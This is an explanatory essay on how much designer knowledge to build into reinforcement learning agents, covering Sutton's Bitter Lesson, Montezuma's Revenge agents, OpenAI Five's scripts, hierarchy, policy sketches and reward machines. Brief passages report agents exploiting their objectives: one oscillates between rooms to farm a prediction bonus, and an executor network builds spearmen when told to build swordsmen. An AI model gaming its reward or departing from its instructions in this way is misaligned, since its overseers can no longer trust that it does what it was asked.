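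Sutton supports this with four examples from the history of AI. A computer using massive search beat Kasparov at chess in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. Go followed the same pattern twenty years later, with learning from self-play added. Statistical methods outperformed hand-coded knowledge of words and the vocal tract in speech recognition, and deep networks replaced hand-designed features in computer vision. Sutton concludes that the contents of minds are too complex to write down, and that researchers should build in only methods that let an agent discover them.

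In Dietterich's taxi task with the fickle passenger, the flat learner eventually overtook the hierarchical one, which is a small example of what Sutton had in mind. This part of his argument applies to structure that the agent cannot depart from. It is much weaker against potential-based shaping or advice that fades with experience, since neither limits what the agent can eventually learn. His point about researchers' time applies to every form of designer-supplied structure.

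The histories are a selection of cases in which general methods won. Sutton also doesn't say how long general methods should take to win, so it is hard to know what evidence would count against his claim.

A week later, the roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* that deep learning had moved the human work elsewhere rather than removing it. People design the convolutional front end of an image network so that it doesn't have to learn that objects can appear anywhere in the picture. They usually have to design the rest of the network and the training regime too, and they label the data. As an example of what goes wrong when something is left out, Brooks cited a network that read a stop sign with pieces of tape on it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. No human would make that mistake, he argued, because people know that stop signs are red.

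His other objections were about the resources deep learning requires. People can learn from a handful of examples where a network may need millions, and only very large companies can afford the biggest training runs. Chips were no longer improving as fast, and a self-driving car's computers already used about 2,500 watts, compared with 20 for a human brain. Special-purpose chips would save power, but engineers would have to design them around particular networks. Brooks wanted researchers to count all the resources a solution requires, including human ingenuity.

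DQN is a convolutional network, so his first objection applies directly to the Atari results. But Sutton had already acknowledged that modern vision systems use convolution and certain kinds of invariance, and nothing else, so the two disagree mostly about how much more to build in. For task structure, I think the important difference is how many tasks one piece of human work helps with. Convolution helps with almost any image, so the same design worked for all 57 games, while a program written for a taxi task is useful only for taxi tasks.

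OpenAI Five supports what Brooks wrote about cost. OpenAI increased its computing power by using more chips rather than relying on faster ones. It used up to 1,536 graphics processors to update the network and well over 100,000 ordinary processor cores to run the games, which was more than any university department could have paid for.

### The game that DQN could not play

DQN scored 0 on Montezuma's Revenge, another of the Atari games, in which the player explores an underground maze of rooms. To earn the first 100 points, the player has to climb down ladders, cross the room past a moving skull and pick up a key. Taking the key to a door earns another 300.

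DQN explores by occasionally choosing a random action, and like the household robot with its cup, it almost never completes every stage by chance. Salimans and Chen reported in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (2018) that random actions earn a reward about once every half a million steps. They avoided this problem by starting each episode from a carefully chosen point in a recording of a human playing the game.

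*Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kulkarni, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2016) returned to subgoals. Its agent, h-DQN, consists of two deep Q-networks. The upper network takes the screen as input and chooses an object, such as a key or a ladder. The lower network chooses joystick actions and receives a reward when the player's character reaches that object, after which the upper network chooses again. The upper network learns from the game's score.

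The designers supplied the list of objects and built a custom object detector for the game. The agent had to learn how to reach each object and in what order to pursue them. The lower network trained on random goals for about 2.3 million steps, and then both networks trained together for another 2 million. The agent first mastered easy goals, such as reaching the middle ladder, and later learned to reach the key. By the end it earned about 400 points per episode, the score for collecting the key and opening one door. According to the paper, to play the whole game the agent would need to discover objects for itself, remember what it had done and be able to abandon a goal halfway.

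General exploration methods eventually did better than this without any game-specific knowledge. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards et al., 2018) gave its agent a bonus for seeing unfamiliar screens. The method uses two networks. The first has fixed random weights, and the second learns to reproduce the first one's output on the screens the agent has visited. The second network's error is small on familiar screens and large on new ones, so it serves as the bonus.

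Burda and colleagues also tried giving the agent a bonus for failing to predict the next screen, instead of the random network's output. The game sometimes repeated the agent's last action at random, so an agent at the edge of a room could never predict whether its next step would take it through. It therefore went back and forth between two rooms, collecting the bonus, and scored 400.

With the random network, the agent averaged 8,152 points, compared with 4,753 for an average human, and it often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level. It rarely finished the level, which has four keys and six doors. Each key works once and the last room is behind two locked doors, so the player has to save two keys by walking past doors that would bring points immediately. A designer who knew the game could have written that rule in one line, but the agent had only the bonus, which was too small to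 make up for the lost points.

The agent that finally completed Montezuma's Revenge did use a designer's knowledge. Go-Explore keeps an archive of the situations, or cells, it has reached. It picks one, returns to it and explores from there, so it doesn't have to survive the whole route by luck every time. A later phase trains a policy on the best routes. In its general form, the method treats two screens as the same cell if they look alike at low resolution. *First return, then explore* (2020) reports that this form found routes with superhuman scores in all 55 games tested. For Montezuma's Revenge, the researchers also tried defining a cell by the room number, the character's coordinates, the level and the keys. *Go-Explore* (2019) found that with these features the agent reached more rooms in about half as many frames. In the 2020 version, the agent used them to reach the end of the third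 level, which completes the game.

| Agent | What the designer supplied about the game | Score |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | nothing | 0 |
| h-DQN | a detector for objects, which serve as subgoals | about 400 |
| PPO, a later standard method, with no exploration bonus | nothing | 2,497 |
| Average human | | 4,753 |
| Random network distillation | nothing | 8,152 |
| Go-Explore with chosen features | room, coordinates, level and keys | 1,731,645 |

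The papers did not all test under the same conditions, but the differences in their results are too large for that to matter much. Go-Explore's features also provide a different kind of knowledge from h-DQN's subgoals. They define which situations count as different and leave the agent to find out what to do in them.

General methods also kept improving. *Learning to Play* mentions a 2020 agent that succeeded on the standard set of 57 games, including Montezuma's Revenge, with a meta-controller that managed the learning in each game. The history of Montezuma's Revenge is therefore consistent with Sutton's argument, but the general solution took seven years to arrive, and in the meantime a little knowledge of the game helped a great deal.

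### The scripts in OpenAI Five

OpenAI Five beat the world champions at Dota 2 in April 2019, by two games to none, and then won 99.4% of more than 7,000 games against the public. People often cite it as a triumph of scale over hand-written knowledge, and mostly it was. But Berner and colleagues list four jobs that hand-written rules still did when it won:

- Each hero improved its abilities in a fixed order.
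- Each hero bought equipment in a fixed order, and a simple rule kept it stocked with consumables such as healing items.
- A rule of thumb kept roughly the most valuable items in the slots where the hero could use them.
- A finite-state machine controlled the courier, a unit that carries items from the shop to the heroes.

The courier's controller could have been part of a hierarchy of abstract machines. Most of these scripts were left over from the start of the project, when the network controlled only a few actions. OpenAI gradually gave the network control of more actions, and stopped when the agent was already superhuman. Berner and colleagues believed that the agent would have played even better without the remaining scripts.

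Handing control of an action from a script to the network could go wrong. Buyback, for example, lets a player pay to bring a dead hero back immediately, and a script originally decided when to use it. When the network took over, it used Buyback worse than the script had, and the rest of its strategy began adapting to games in which everyone misused it. OpenAI went back and let the network control Buyback in a few of the training games at first, then gradually in all of them. Such a gradual handover is a sensible way to remove structure in general, and it resembles how Dietterich gradually ended his agent's reliance on its subtasks.

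The reward contained much more human knowledge. The agent earned points for winning, but also for gold, experience, health and destroyed buildings, and it lost points for dying or for leaving its assigned part of the map. Team members set these amounts at the start, based on their familiarity with the game. They modelled the reward loosely on potential-based shaping, but its guarantee does not hold here. For instance, the agent keeps the reward for gold that it later loses, whereas true potential-based shaping would subtract that reward when the gold was lost.

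In a smaller experiment, the agent received rewards only for winning or losing. It learned much more slowly but reached a skill rating of 155, on a scale where random play rates 0, a hand-scripted opponent about 100, and the version that beat the champions 254. The detailed reward therefore greatly improved sample efficiency, but the agent could learn to play reasonably well without it. Nobody has shown whether it could have reached 254 that way.

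### What hierarchy actually contributes

Some deep learning researchers had kept working on hierarchies, and on certain robot tasks their agents succeeded where flat ones failed completely. Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019) tried to find out why in *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?* This success needed explaining because in a Markov decision process, a flat policy that makes a new decision at every step can already be optimal.

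The experiments used four tasks with a simulated four-legged robot called an ant. In AntMaze, the robot walks to the end of a U-shaped corridor. In AntPush, it has to push a large block aside to reach its target. In AntBlock and AntBlockMaze, it pushes a small block to a given place. The best hierarchical agent, HIRO, has two levels. Every ten steps, the upper policy picks a location relative to the robot, and the lower policy moves the joints to get there and receives a reward for getting closer. Flat agents made almost no progress on any of the tasks in 10 million steps.

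Nachum and colleagues separated four benefits that people had claimed for hierarchy:

| Claimed benefit | The idea | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Longer steps in training | The upper policy sees a shorter task, so rewards spread back faster | Helps, but a flat agent can get the same benefit from multi-step rewards |
| Longer steps in exploration | The agent keeps trying one thing for a while and gets further from where it started | Important, for flat agents too |
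| Meaningful actions in training | It is easier to learn the value of going somewhere than of turning a joint | Negligible |
| Meaningful actions in exploration | Trying random places covers more ground than turning joints at random | Important, for flat agents too |

The upper policy normally chooses a new location every ten steps and learns from stretches of ten steps. The researchers' first experiment varied these two numbers independently. Learning worked about equally well with any stretch longer than one step, while longer intervals between choices tended to help on three of the four tasks. But even an agent that chose a new location at every step made some progress, so the length of the interval could not explain the whole gap.

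Next they trained an ordinary flat agent, which they called a shadow agent, alongside the hierarchical one and drew 30% of its training data from the hierarchical agent's experience. If choosing locations made learning easier, the shadow agent should have done worse, because it had to learn everything in terms of joints. It did about as well as the hierarchical agent on three tasks and slightly worse on AntMaze.

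The shadow agent did need multi-step rewards, where each update adds up several real rewards before relying on an estimate. In the taxi example, the value of a delivery moved back one square per episode, and with three-step rewards it would move back three. But a flat agent with multi-step rewards still failed when it learned only from its own experience, because it lacked the experience that the hierarchical agent had collected.

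So the researchers looked for simpler ways to collect it. In Explore & Exploit, one flat agent learns to solve the task and another learns to reach random locations. Every few steps, control of the robot goes to the first agent with probability 0.8 or to the second with probability 0.2, and both learn from everything that happens. In Switching Ensemble, five flat agents learn to solve the task and take turns at random. Neither method has an upper policy that directs a lower one. Each matched the hierarchical agent on three of the four tasks. Explore & Exploit fell short on AntBlockMaze, and Switching Ensemble fell short on AntPush.

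In a further test, merging the policies' separate networks into one made every method perform worse, with or without a hierarchy.

The study covered only two-level hierarchies with a fixed interval, on one family of tasks. It did not test whether skills learned on one task help with another, which is one of the main reasons people want hierarchies. The researchers had fixed the goals as x and y coordinates to keep the comparison clean. Explore & Exploit also explored by trying to reach locations, so it removed the hierarchy but kept a designer's hint that location matters. Switching Ensemble had no such hint and still did well on three tasks.

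The finding fits the older evidence. Exploration was also the likely source of the gain when Dietterich rewrote Parr and Russell's machines. Nachum and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Jong, Hester and Stone, which found that exploration was a key benefit of options too, but only with specially designed options and a lot of prior knowledge. Most of the other gains in that study came from experience replay, which a flat agent can use just as well and which DQN used from the start.

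### Why agents did not learn the hierarchy themselves

One compromise was to keep the hierarchy but have the agent learn it. Two well-known attempts date from 2017. In option-critic, by Bacon, Harb and Precup, the designer chooses only the number of options, and the agent learns their policies and stopping rules from the task's reward. In FeUdal Networks, by Vezhnevets and colleagues, a manager network sets goals for a worker network in a learned representation. Neither method needs a person to name objects or write subtasks, so both can work from pixels.

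One difficulty with learning a hierarchy is that the agent needs reward to learn from. Option-critic improves its options using the reward they earn, and in a game like Montezuma's Revenge there is hardly any until the agent can already do something complicated. A hand-written option for fetching the key is useful because the agent can use it before earning any reward. FeUdal Networks rewards the worker for following the manager's goals, but the manager still has to learn from the score which goals are worth setting.

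The task's reward does not favour a sensible division into parts. Since a flat policy can be optimal, the agent loses no reward if one option takes over the whole task or if every option stops after a single step. Both happen in practice, and researchers have had to add terms to the objective to prevent them. Some theorems show that options speed up learning, but Nachum and colleagues point out that these theorems assume the agent already has near-optimal options.

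If the gain is mostly better exploration, an exploration bonus or a few agents taking turns can also provide it. Both are much simpler to build than a system that has to discover its own subtasks while it learns to carry them out.

Learned options also lack names, which hand-written options have whether or not they speed up learning. A designer can read the taxi program, see that `get` comes before `put`, and change it. With learned options, she can't tell which one fetches the passenger until someone has watched them run.

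## Policy sketches

*Modular Multitask Reinforcement Learning with Policy Sketches* (Andreas, Klein and Levine, 2017) presents a method between hand-written and learned options. A person names the subtasks, and the agent learns how to perform them.

A policy sketch is an ordered list of subtask names for a task, without definitions of those names. In a crafting game, for example, the sketch for making a plank is "get wood, use toolshed", and the sketch for making a stick is "get wood, use workbench". The English names are only for human readers. The agent would learn just as well from "A, B" and "A, C", because it learns from the two lists only that both tasks begin with the same subtask. It receives no reward for picking up wood and no signal that a subtask is complete. The designer therefore doesn't have to build a detector for completed subtasks, which h-DQN needed for Montezuma's Revenge.

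### One network for each name

For each name, the agent has a small neural network, the subpolicy. The network takes in features of the current state and outputs a probability for every ordinary action and for one extra action, STOP. The agent samples actions from the first network until it draws STOP, then moves to the network for the next name in the sketch. Each subpolicy is an option that can start in any state and learns when to end. If two sketches contain the same name, the two tasks share that network.

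The networks output probabilities instead of Q-values, so they learn by a different rule, the policy gradient. After a batch of episodes, the program changes the weights θ of the network for each name b:

θ_b ← θ_b + α Σ ∇log π_b(a | s) · (q − c_τ(s))

The sum runs over the actions this network took. The gradient ∇log π_b(a | s) is the direction to change the weights to make action a more likely in state s. The agent went on to collect the return q, and the critic c_τ(s), a second learned function, estimates the return it could expect from state s in task τ. The update makes an action more likely if its return was higher than expected and less likely if it was lower.

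Each task has its own critic because a critic for each subpolicy would have no single correct value to learn. Suppose the agent has just picked up wood, and the toolshed is two steps away and the workbench ten. With a final reward of 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the best possible return from here is 0.9 if the task is to make a plank and about 0.39 if it is to make a stick. A critic for "get wood" would learn roughly the average, 0.64. The subpolicy's actions would then be reinforced when the agent made a plank and discouraged when it made a stick, even though they were the same both times. These errors cancel out on average, but they make learning noisier.

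The last component is a curriculum. The agent starts with the tasks that have the shortest sketches. When its average reward exceeds 0.8 on each of them, it adds the tasks whose sketches are one name longer. It practises most on the available tasks where its average reward is lowest. By the time it attempts a five-part task, most of the subpolicies it needs already work.

### How "get wood" acquires a meaning

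At first every network acts at random. Occasionally an episode ends with a plank by chance, and training makes each action in that episode more likely in the network that took it. Suppose that in one such episode the "get wood" network did all the work, including the part at the toolshed. If planks were the only task, this division of labour would work as well as any other, and training would not correct it.

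But the same network also starts the stick task, and its input doesn't include which task the agent is doing. If the agent makes a plank during the stick task, it arrives at the workbench with no wood and earns nothing, so the actions that made the plank become less likely again. Both tasks reinforce picking up wood because it helps in both.

The opposite mistake is for "get wood" to stop immediately and leave the next network to collect the wood. The plank and stick tasks alone don't rule this out, although the toolshed and workbench networks would then each have to learn to collect wood separately. "Get wood" appears in the sketches for eight of the full game's ten tasks. "Use toolshed" also follows "get grass" in the sketch for making rope, where fetching wood first would waste time. With enough overlap between sketches, the easiest solution is usually the one the designer intended.

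### Crafting, mazes and a cliff

The crafting game is a small two-dimensional world inspired by Minecraft, and its sketches are two to five names long. To get gold, for example, the agent collects iron and wood, makes a bridge at the factory and crosses the water. In the second environment, a maze, the agent goes through a series of rooms, some behind locked doors, and the sketch lists the direction to take from each room. In the third, a cliff, a simulated four-legged robot has to follow a narrow winding path by moving individual joints. The names in its sketches are compass directions, so the robot has to learn how to walk in each direction. The cliff environment also gives small rewards for progress, while the other two reward only the final goal.

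In all three environments, the modular agent, with one network per name, learned faster than the alternatives and ended with much more reward. One of those alternatives was a deep-learning version of Parr and Russell's machines. For the crafting game, Andreas and colleagues also held out two tasks, making a bed and making an axe, and reported the fraction of tasks each agent completed:

| Agent | Tasks it trained on | New tasks, with a sketch | New tasks, without a sketch |
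|---|---|---|---|
| Modular | .89 | .77 | .76 |
| Joint: one network that gets the whole sketch as input | .49 | .01 | – |
| Independent: a separate network for each task | .44 | – | .01 |
| Option-critic: learns its own options | .47 | – | .42 |

The joint network had the same information as the modular agent but did hardly better than option-critic, which had no sketches. So the sketches helped mainly by determining which network was in control. *Let the Mind Conceive, Let the Hand Achieve* (2026), a robotics paper, reports a similar result with a much larger model. The same robot policy completed an average of 0.93 subtasks in a row when it received the full instruction, and 3.60 when a separate component managed the sequence.

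For the new tasks with a sketch, the modular agent ran the listed subpolicies in order with no further training. The .77 slightly overstates how well it generalizes to new tasks. The sketch for the axe is "get wood, use workbench, get iron, use toolshed", and the sketch for getting a gem, which was still in the training set, begins with the same four names. The agent had therefore already practised one of its two new tasks from start to finish, and only the bed required a new combination.

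The agent did almost as well without a sketch, when it had to learn by trial and error which subpolicy to call next. A sketch therefore adds little on tasks of this length once the subpolicies exist. This fits Nachum and colleagues' finding that hierarchy helps mainly with exploration.

The critic and the curriculum both improved learning. With a single constant in place of the critic, the agent reached less than half the performance of the full version after 3 million episodes. Letting the critic's estimate depend on the state or on the task helped, and using both worked best. Starting with short sketches and practising weak tasks more often each sped up learning, and the combination was best. Training still took millions of episodes, which is a lot for a small grid world.

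### What a list cannot express

A sketch has no branches or loops, so a designer can't write "if there is water in the way, build a bridge" or "collect wood until there is enough". *PLOTS* (2019) includes a task in which the agent gathers several pieces of wood, makes planks and builds a raft. The sketch for this task is 16 names long, with only nine different names.

A list also forces an order on subtasks that don't need one. A bridge takes iron and wood, and the agent could collect either first, but the sketch puts iron first even when the wood is closer. *Automata Guided Reinforcement Learning With Demonstrations* (2018) criticized sketches for allowing only sequences, and *Reward Machines* (2020) recast the ten crafting tasks without the unnecessary orderings. *Program Guided Agent* (Sun, Wu and Lim, 2020) replaced the list with a formal program. The agent chooses each subtask based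 on its current circumstances, and it could follow more complex programs than those it had trained on. In *Synthesizing Reactive Character Behaviors for Continuous Games via Programmatic Policy Search* (2026), "policy sketch" instead means a program with a hole that a search procedure fills.

The agent of Andreas and colleagues has to call the networks in the order the sketch lists, but within a subtask each network may take any action or stop at once. This makes a mistake in the sketch less serious than one in a partial program, but it also means that a subpolicy need not do what its name suggests. For example, the sketch for getting gold ends with "use bridge", so the "use bridge" network also has to pick up the gold. No other sketch includes "use bridge", so training on other tasks does not discourage this.

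Andreas and colleagues took the results on new tasks as a sign that the subpolicies had learned the behaviors their names suggest. The results show that the subpolicies work in new combinations, but a designer still has to watch "use bridge" run to know exactly what it does.

### Adding demonstrations

Demonstrations tie the names to behaviour more directly. Shiarlis, Wulfmeier and colleagues (2018), in *TACO*, trained agents on recordings of successful behaviour, each with a sketch but with nothing to mark where one subtask ends and the next begins. An obvious approach is to find the boundaries first and then train each subpolicy to imitate its own segment. TACO does both at once by considering every possible way to cut up the recording. Let A(t, l) be the probability that the current subpolicies, following the sketch, make the first t recorded moves and are then in subtask l. It follows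 from the values one step earlier:

A(t, l) = π_l(a_t | s_t) × [A(t−1, l−1) · π_{l−1}(STOP | s_t) + A(t−1, l) · (1 − π_l(STOP | s_t))]

The first term in the brackets covers the case where the previous subtask has just stopped, and the second covers the case where subtask l continues. Training adjusts the networks to maximize this probability for the last move and the last name in the sketch. A subpolicy that already predicts a stretch of the recording well therefore gets more of the credit for it.

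In one test, a simulated robot arm typed PINs on a keypad. The agents trained on four-digit PINs and then had to type five-digit ones on a keypad layout they had never seen. Agents that found the boundaries between subtasks before learning the subpolicies labelled at least 90% of the steps correctly but never completed a PIN, because a few wrong labels around each boundary ruined the subpolicies. With 1,000 or more recordings, TACO did better than agents trained on the true boundaries.

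*Learning Rational Subgoals from Demonstrations and Instructions* (Luo, Mao and colleagues, 2023) makes each name stand for a learned test instead of a policy. The test estimates whether the named subgoal holds in a given state, and a planner searches for actions that make it hold. Task descriptions can combine names with "then", "or" and "and". In a crafting world, the system completed 97.8% of tasks that combined the names in new ways, while agents that learned policies from the same descriptions completed 0.3%. Much of this gap comes from the planner, which has an exact model of a world without randomness. A learned test is also easier to check than a learned policy, because a person can look at the states where it comes out true.

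### From symbols to English

A fixed list of symbols can't be used to describe new steps. *Skill Induction and Planning with Latent Language* (Sharma, Torralba and Andreas, 2021) replaced the symbols with ordinary English, such as "pick up the apple on the table". One network writes a list of steps for a goal, and another turns each step into actions in a simulated household. People had described the steps in only about 2,000 of the 21,000 demonstrations, and the system inferred descriptions for the rest.

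It got 56% of subtasks right, compared with 58% when every demonstration had a description. Without a pretrained language model to start from, it got 49%. The system completed no whole tasks until the researchers added a separate component for finding objects, which raised the completion rate to 16.1%. The first network could also plan for unfamiliar goals, though not always sensibly. For "clean the bowl then slice it", its plan included slicing the bowl with a knife. Language models now write lists of subtasks for other learners too. In *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026), the language model has to write every subtask in the form "verb + noun", and the resulting list looks very much like a policy sketch.

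For *Ask Your Humans*, Chen, Gupta and Marino (2020) collected 5,601 crafting games in which people typed each instruction before carrying it out. Their agent learned to write its own next instruction and act on it. It succeeded on 35 new tasks 69% of the time, compared with 55% for an agent with the same demonstrations and rewards but no language. The researchers stopped training the part that writes instructions before training on reward, because reward training distorted its English.

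Jacob, Lewis and Andreas (2021), in *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift*, studied this distortion in a strategy game. An instructor network chose an English command and an executor network carried it out. Both were first trained to imitate human players, then trained only on wins and losses. The executor began building spearmen when commanded to build swordsmen, because spearmen are slightly stronger in this game and building them won more often.

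A toy game shows how the meanings of words can reverse completely. The instructor sees which of two buttons is correct and names one, and the executor presses one. Let i be the probability that the instructor names the correct button, and e the probability that the executor presses the named button. They win with probability ie + (1 − i)(1 − e), because two mistakes cancel out. Training therefore lowers e whenever i is below ½, and raises i whenever e is above ½. If they start at i = 0.2 and e = 0.6, the executor learns to do the opposite of each command before the instructor learns to name the correct button, and they end up winning every time with the two words swapped. Jacob and colleagues proved that this happens whenever i + e starts below 1.

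Their remedy was to share the executor between tasks. Suppose a second game reverses the correct buttons and has its own instructor, which starts with the same habits. If the first instructor starts out wrong 80% of the time, the second starts out right 80% of the time. The two games then push the executor in opposite directions, so it keeps its interpretation of each word while the instructors adapt. Sharing "get wood" between the planks and sticks tasks similarly limits what that name can come to mean.

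In the strategy game, sharing the executor between three versions of the rules reduced the drift but didn't eliminate it. Paired with an instructor that still used words as people do, the shared executor won 60.7% of games, and the one trained on a single version won 48.4%. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) describes a similar drift in the written reasoning of language models. If training rewards only the final answer, the reasoning can depart from normal usage, and even the meanings of words can change.

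## Reward machines

A reward machine is a finite-state machine that tracks progress on a task and determines which rewards apply. A policy sketch lists subtasks in order, but the agent gets no signal when it completes one. A reward machine provides that signal and can also express choices and loops.

A learner normally receives each reward as a bare number and has to find out by trial what earned it. In *Reward Machines*, Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues point out that agents don't perceive rewards in the world, so someone has to program the rewards, even for a physical robot. That code already contains useful knowledge, such as the fact that fetching the coffee comes before delivering it. The researchers therefore proposed reward machines, which express the code in a form the learner can read. They first published the idea in 2018 and later extended it.

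### Delivering coffee without breaking anything

The main example is an office on a grid of 12 by 9 squares. A robot moves in four directions, picks up coffee by stepping onto a coffee machine's square, and delivers it by stepping into the office. Some squares hold decorations, which break if the robot steps on them. The task is to deliver coffee without breaking a decoration. The robot receives a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise.

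The robot observes only its position. Stepping into the office earns a point if the robot is carrying coffee and nothing if it isn't, and the position doesn't show which is the case. The reward therefore depends on the history, so the task is not a Markov decision process. The reward machine supplies the missing memory:

| Machine state | Event | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ (no coffee yet) | coffee | u₁ | 0 |
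| u₀ | decoration | end | 0 |
| u₀ | anything else | u₀ | 0 |
| u₁ (has coffee) | office | end | 1 |
| u₁ | decoration | end | 0 |
| u₁ | anything else | u₁ | 0 |

Formally, the designer chooses a set of events and then specifies a finite set U of machine states, a starting state u₀, a set F of final states and two functions, δᵤ and δᵣ. If u is the current machine state and σ is the set of events that have just occurred, δᵤ(u, σ) is the next machine state and δᵣ(u, σ) is the reward. In the more general version, each machine state outputs a reward function over the environment's states and actions. A designer needs this version, for example, to penalize a running robot for the force it uses.

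The designer also has to provide a labelling function, which detects which high-level events have just occurred. Given a transition from state s to state s′ under action a, it returns the set of events σ = L(s, a, s′). In the office example, it only has to look up what is on the agent's square.

The agent then chooses its actions based on the pair (s, u), where s is its position and u is the machine state. These pairs are the states of an ordinary Markov decision process, the product of the environment and the machine. In the office, the product has 108 × 2 = 216 states, not counting the final ones. Any reinforcement learning algorithm can run on the product, and one that is guaranteed to find the best policy in a Markov decision process will find it here too. The baseline in the experiments below learns on the product and makes no other use of the machine.

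Unlike a partial program, a reward machine leaves every behaviour open to the agent, so the best policy for the task is always available. The robot may walk into the office first or trample every decoration, but it earns no reward for doing so. However, the machine defines the task, so any mistake in it becomes part of what the agent learns to do. Toro Icarte and colleagues acknowledge that reward machines do not generally prevent designers from forgetting to penalize a harmful side effect.

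### Writing the task as a formula

Designers don't have to draw the machine themselves. They can describe the task in linear temporal logic, or LTL, which combines "and", "or" and "not" with operators about time, such as "next", "always", "eventually" and "until". The coffee task becomes:

(NOT decoration) UNTIL [coffee AND ((NOT decoration) UNTIL office)]

One way to turn this into a machine is to work out, after each event, which part of the formula the robot still has to satisfy. An empty square leaves the formula unchanged. Coffee reduces it to "(NOT decoration) UNTIL office". If the robot then reaches the office, the formula becomes true, and if it steps on a decoration before that, the formula becomes false. Each of the four possible remainders becomes a machine state. The original formula is u₀, the reduced formula is u₁, and true and false are the successful and unsuccessful endings.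 The designer attaches a reward of 1 to the successful ending.

*LTL and Beyond* (Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues, 2019) proposed reward machines as a common format for rewards and showed how to translate linear temporal logic (LTL) and several other formal languages into them automatically. Researchers can then write learning algorithms for reward machines alone, and designers can use whichever of these languages they prefer.

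A reward machine can express any task that depends on the history only through regular languages, which are the patterns a finite automaton can recognize. Such tasks include sequences, alternatives, subtasks in any order, endless patrols and prohibitions. A machine can also count up to a fixed limit by using one state for each number. It can't express "deliver as many parcels as you collected" if the number of parcels is unlimited, because that would take infinitely many states.

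Some later reward machines have extra memory. *Counting Reward Automata* (2023) adds counters, and *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) adds a stack, a list whose most recent item is removed first. In one task from the 2025 paper, an agent must find a treasure in a maze and return by the same path. The machine adds each move to the stack during the search and removes them on the way back.

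The extra memory can make learning harder, because the agent may need a separate value for everything the memory could contain. On the way back through the maze, the top item of the stack alone determines the right move. An agent given only this item learned to solve mazes of up to 20 by 20 squares, while one given the whole stack solved only the 5 by 5 maze. A machine with counters instead of a stack had to encode the path as a single huge number. A Q-learning agent using this machine also solved only the smallest maze, partly because updating the counters took so long that episodes ran out of time.

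### Counterfactual experience

Suppose the robot enters the office without coffee. The baseline learns only that this step earned nothing. But the reward machine also specifies that, with coffee, the same step would have earned 1 point and ended the task. Toro Icarte and colleagues use this information in a method called counterfactual experiences for reward machines (CRM). After every real step, the agent makes one update for each machine state, as if it had taken the step in that state.

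For example, let the learning rate be 0.5, the discount factor 0.9 and all Q-values zero. The robot has no coffee, stands on the square s just north of the office and moves south. The two updates are:

- for u₀, the real machine state: Q(s, u₀, South) ← 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (0 + 0.9 × 0) = 0
- for u₁, the counterfactual one: Q(s, u₁, South) ← 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5

The next time the robot moves onto s from the square above, still without coffee, the counterfactual update gives that move a value of 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225. The robot can therefore learn the route to the office, which it will need once it has coffee, before it ever finds a coffee machine.

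The counterfactual experiences are as accurate as the real one because the robot's next position depends on its current position and action, not on the machine state. Q-learning with CRM therefore still converges to the best policy. CRM requires an off-policy learner, one that can learn from actions a different policy chose. Q-learning can do this, but the basic policy-gradient rule that Andreas and colleagues used for sketches can't.

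### One option for each edge

The machine can also serve as a ready-made hierarchy. In HRM, the agent learns an option for each edge of the machine, and an upper policy chooses among the edges that leave the current state. If the task is to bring both coffee and mail to the office, the upper policy chooses which to fetch first and can learn to pick whichever is closer. Each option earns a bonus when the machine crosses its edge. All the options learn from every step, whichever is in control.

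These options are short-sighted. The environment has two coffee machines, and the option for getting coffee goes to the nearer one because that brings its bonus soonest. If the other machine is on the way to the office, the robot wastes steps. The option ends when the robot has the coffee, so its reward doesn't account for the walk that follows. Dietterich's robot left the room by the wrong door for the same reason.

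### Automatic shaping

The third method derives potential-based shaping from the machine. The program treats the machine itself as a tiny Markov decision process in which the agent can trigger any event it likes, and calculates the value of each machine state. With γ = 0.9, the value of u₁ is 1, because the office is one event away. The value of u₀ is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Toro Icarte and colleagues then use the negative of each value as the potential, so Φ(u₀) = −0.9, Φ(u₁) = −1 and Φ(end) = 0. The bonus for each step is γΦ(u′) − Φ(u), as in the previous sections:

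| Step | Calculation | Bonus | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing happens, no coffee yet | 0.9 × (−0.9) + 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Robot picks up coffee | 0.9 × (−1) + 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Nothing happens, robot has coffee | 0.9 × (−1) + 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Robot delivers coffee | 0 + 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Robot breaks a decoration before getting coffee | 0 + 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Robot breaks a decoration while carrying coffee | 0 + 1 | 1 | 1 |

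The discounted bonuses add up to −Φ(u₀) = 0.9 whatever the robot does, so the 0.9 it earns for breaking a decoration gives it no incentive to break one. If it breaks a decoration on its first move, it receives the 0.9 all at once. If it wanders around forever without coffee, it receives 0.09 + 0.9 × 0.09 + 0.9² × 0.09 + … = 0.9.

Now suppose it gets the coffee on its third move and delivers it on its fifth. Its return is

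0.09 + 0.9 × 0.09 + 0 + 0.9³ × 0.1 + 0.9⁴ × 2 = 1.556

which is the same 0.9 plus 0.9⁴ = 0.656, the discounted value of the original point for delivery. Every policy's return has gone up by 0.9, so delivering the coffee is still best and breaking a decoration is still no better than doing nothing. A designer might prefer to give the bad ending a lower potential than the good one, but the guarantee requires the same potential for all final states.

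Shaping made learning faster in the grid experiments. The researchers describe the bonuses as an incentive to get the coffee, since an uneventful step earns 0.1 with coffee and 0.09 without. Wiewiora's equivalence between shaping and initial Q-values suggests a different explanation. All Q-values in these experiments started at 2, although the best possible return on the coffee task is 1. Shaping with these potentials has the same effect as starting the Q-values at 2 − 0.9 = 1.1 before the coffee and 2 − 1 = 1 after it. Those starting points are closer to the true values, so the learner probably spent less time ruling out rewards that didn't exist.

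### What the experiments found

Toro Icarte and colleagues tested the methods in four environments. The baseline also received the reward machine's state as input, so it had the same memory as the other agents. Any advantage the other agents had over the baseline comes from using the machine's structure.

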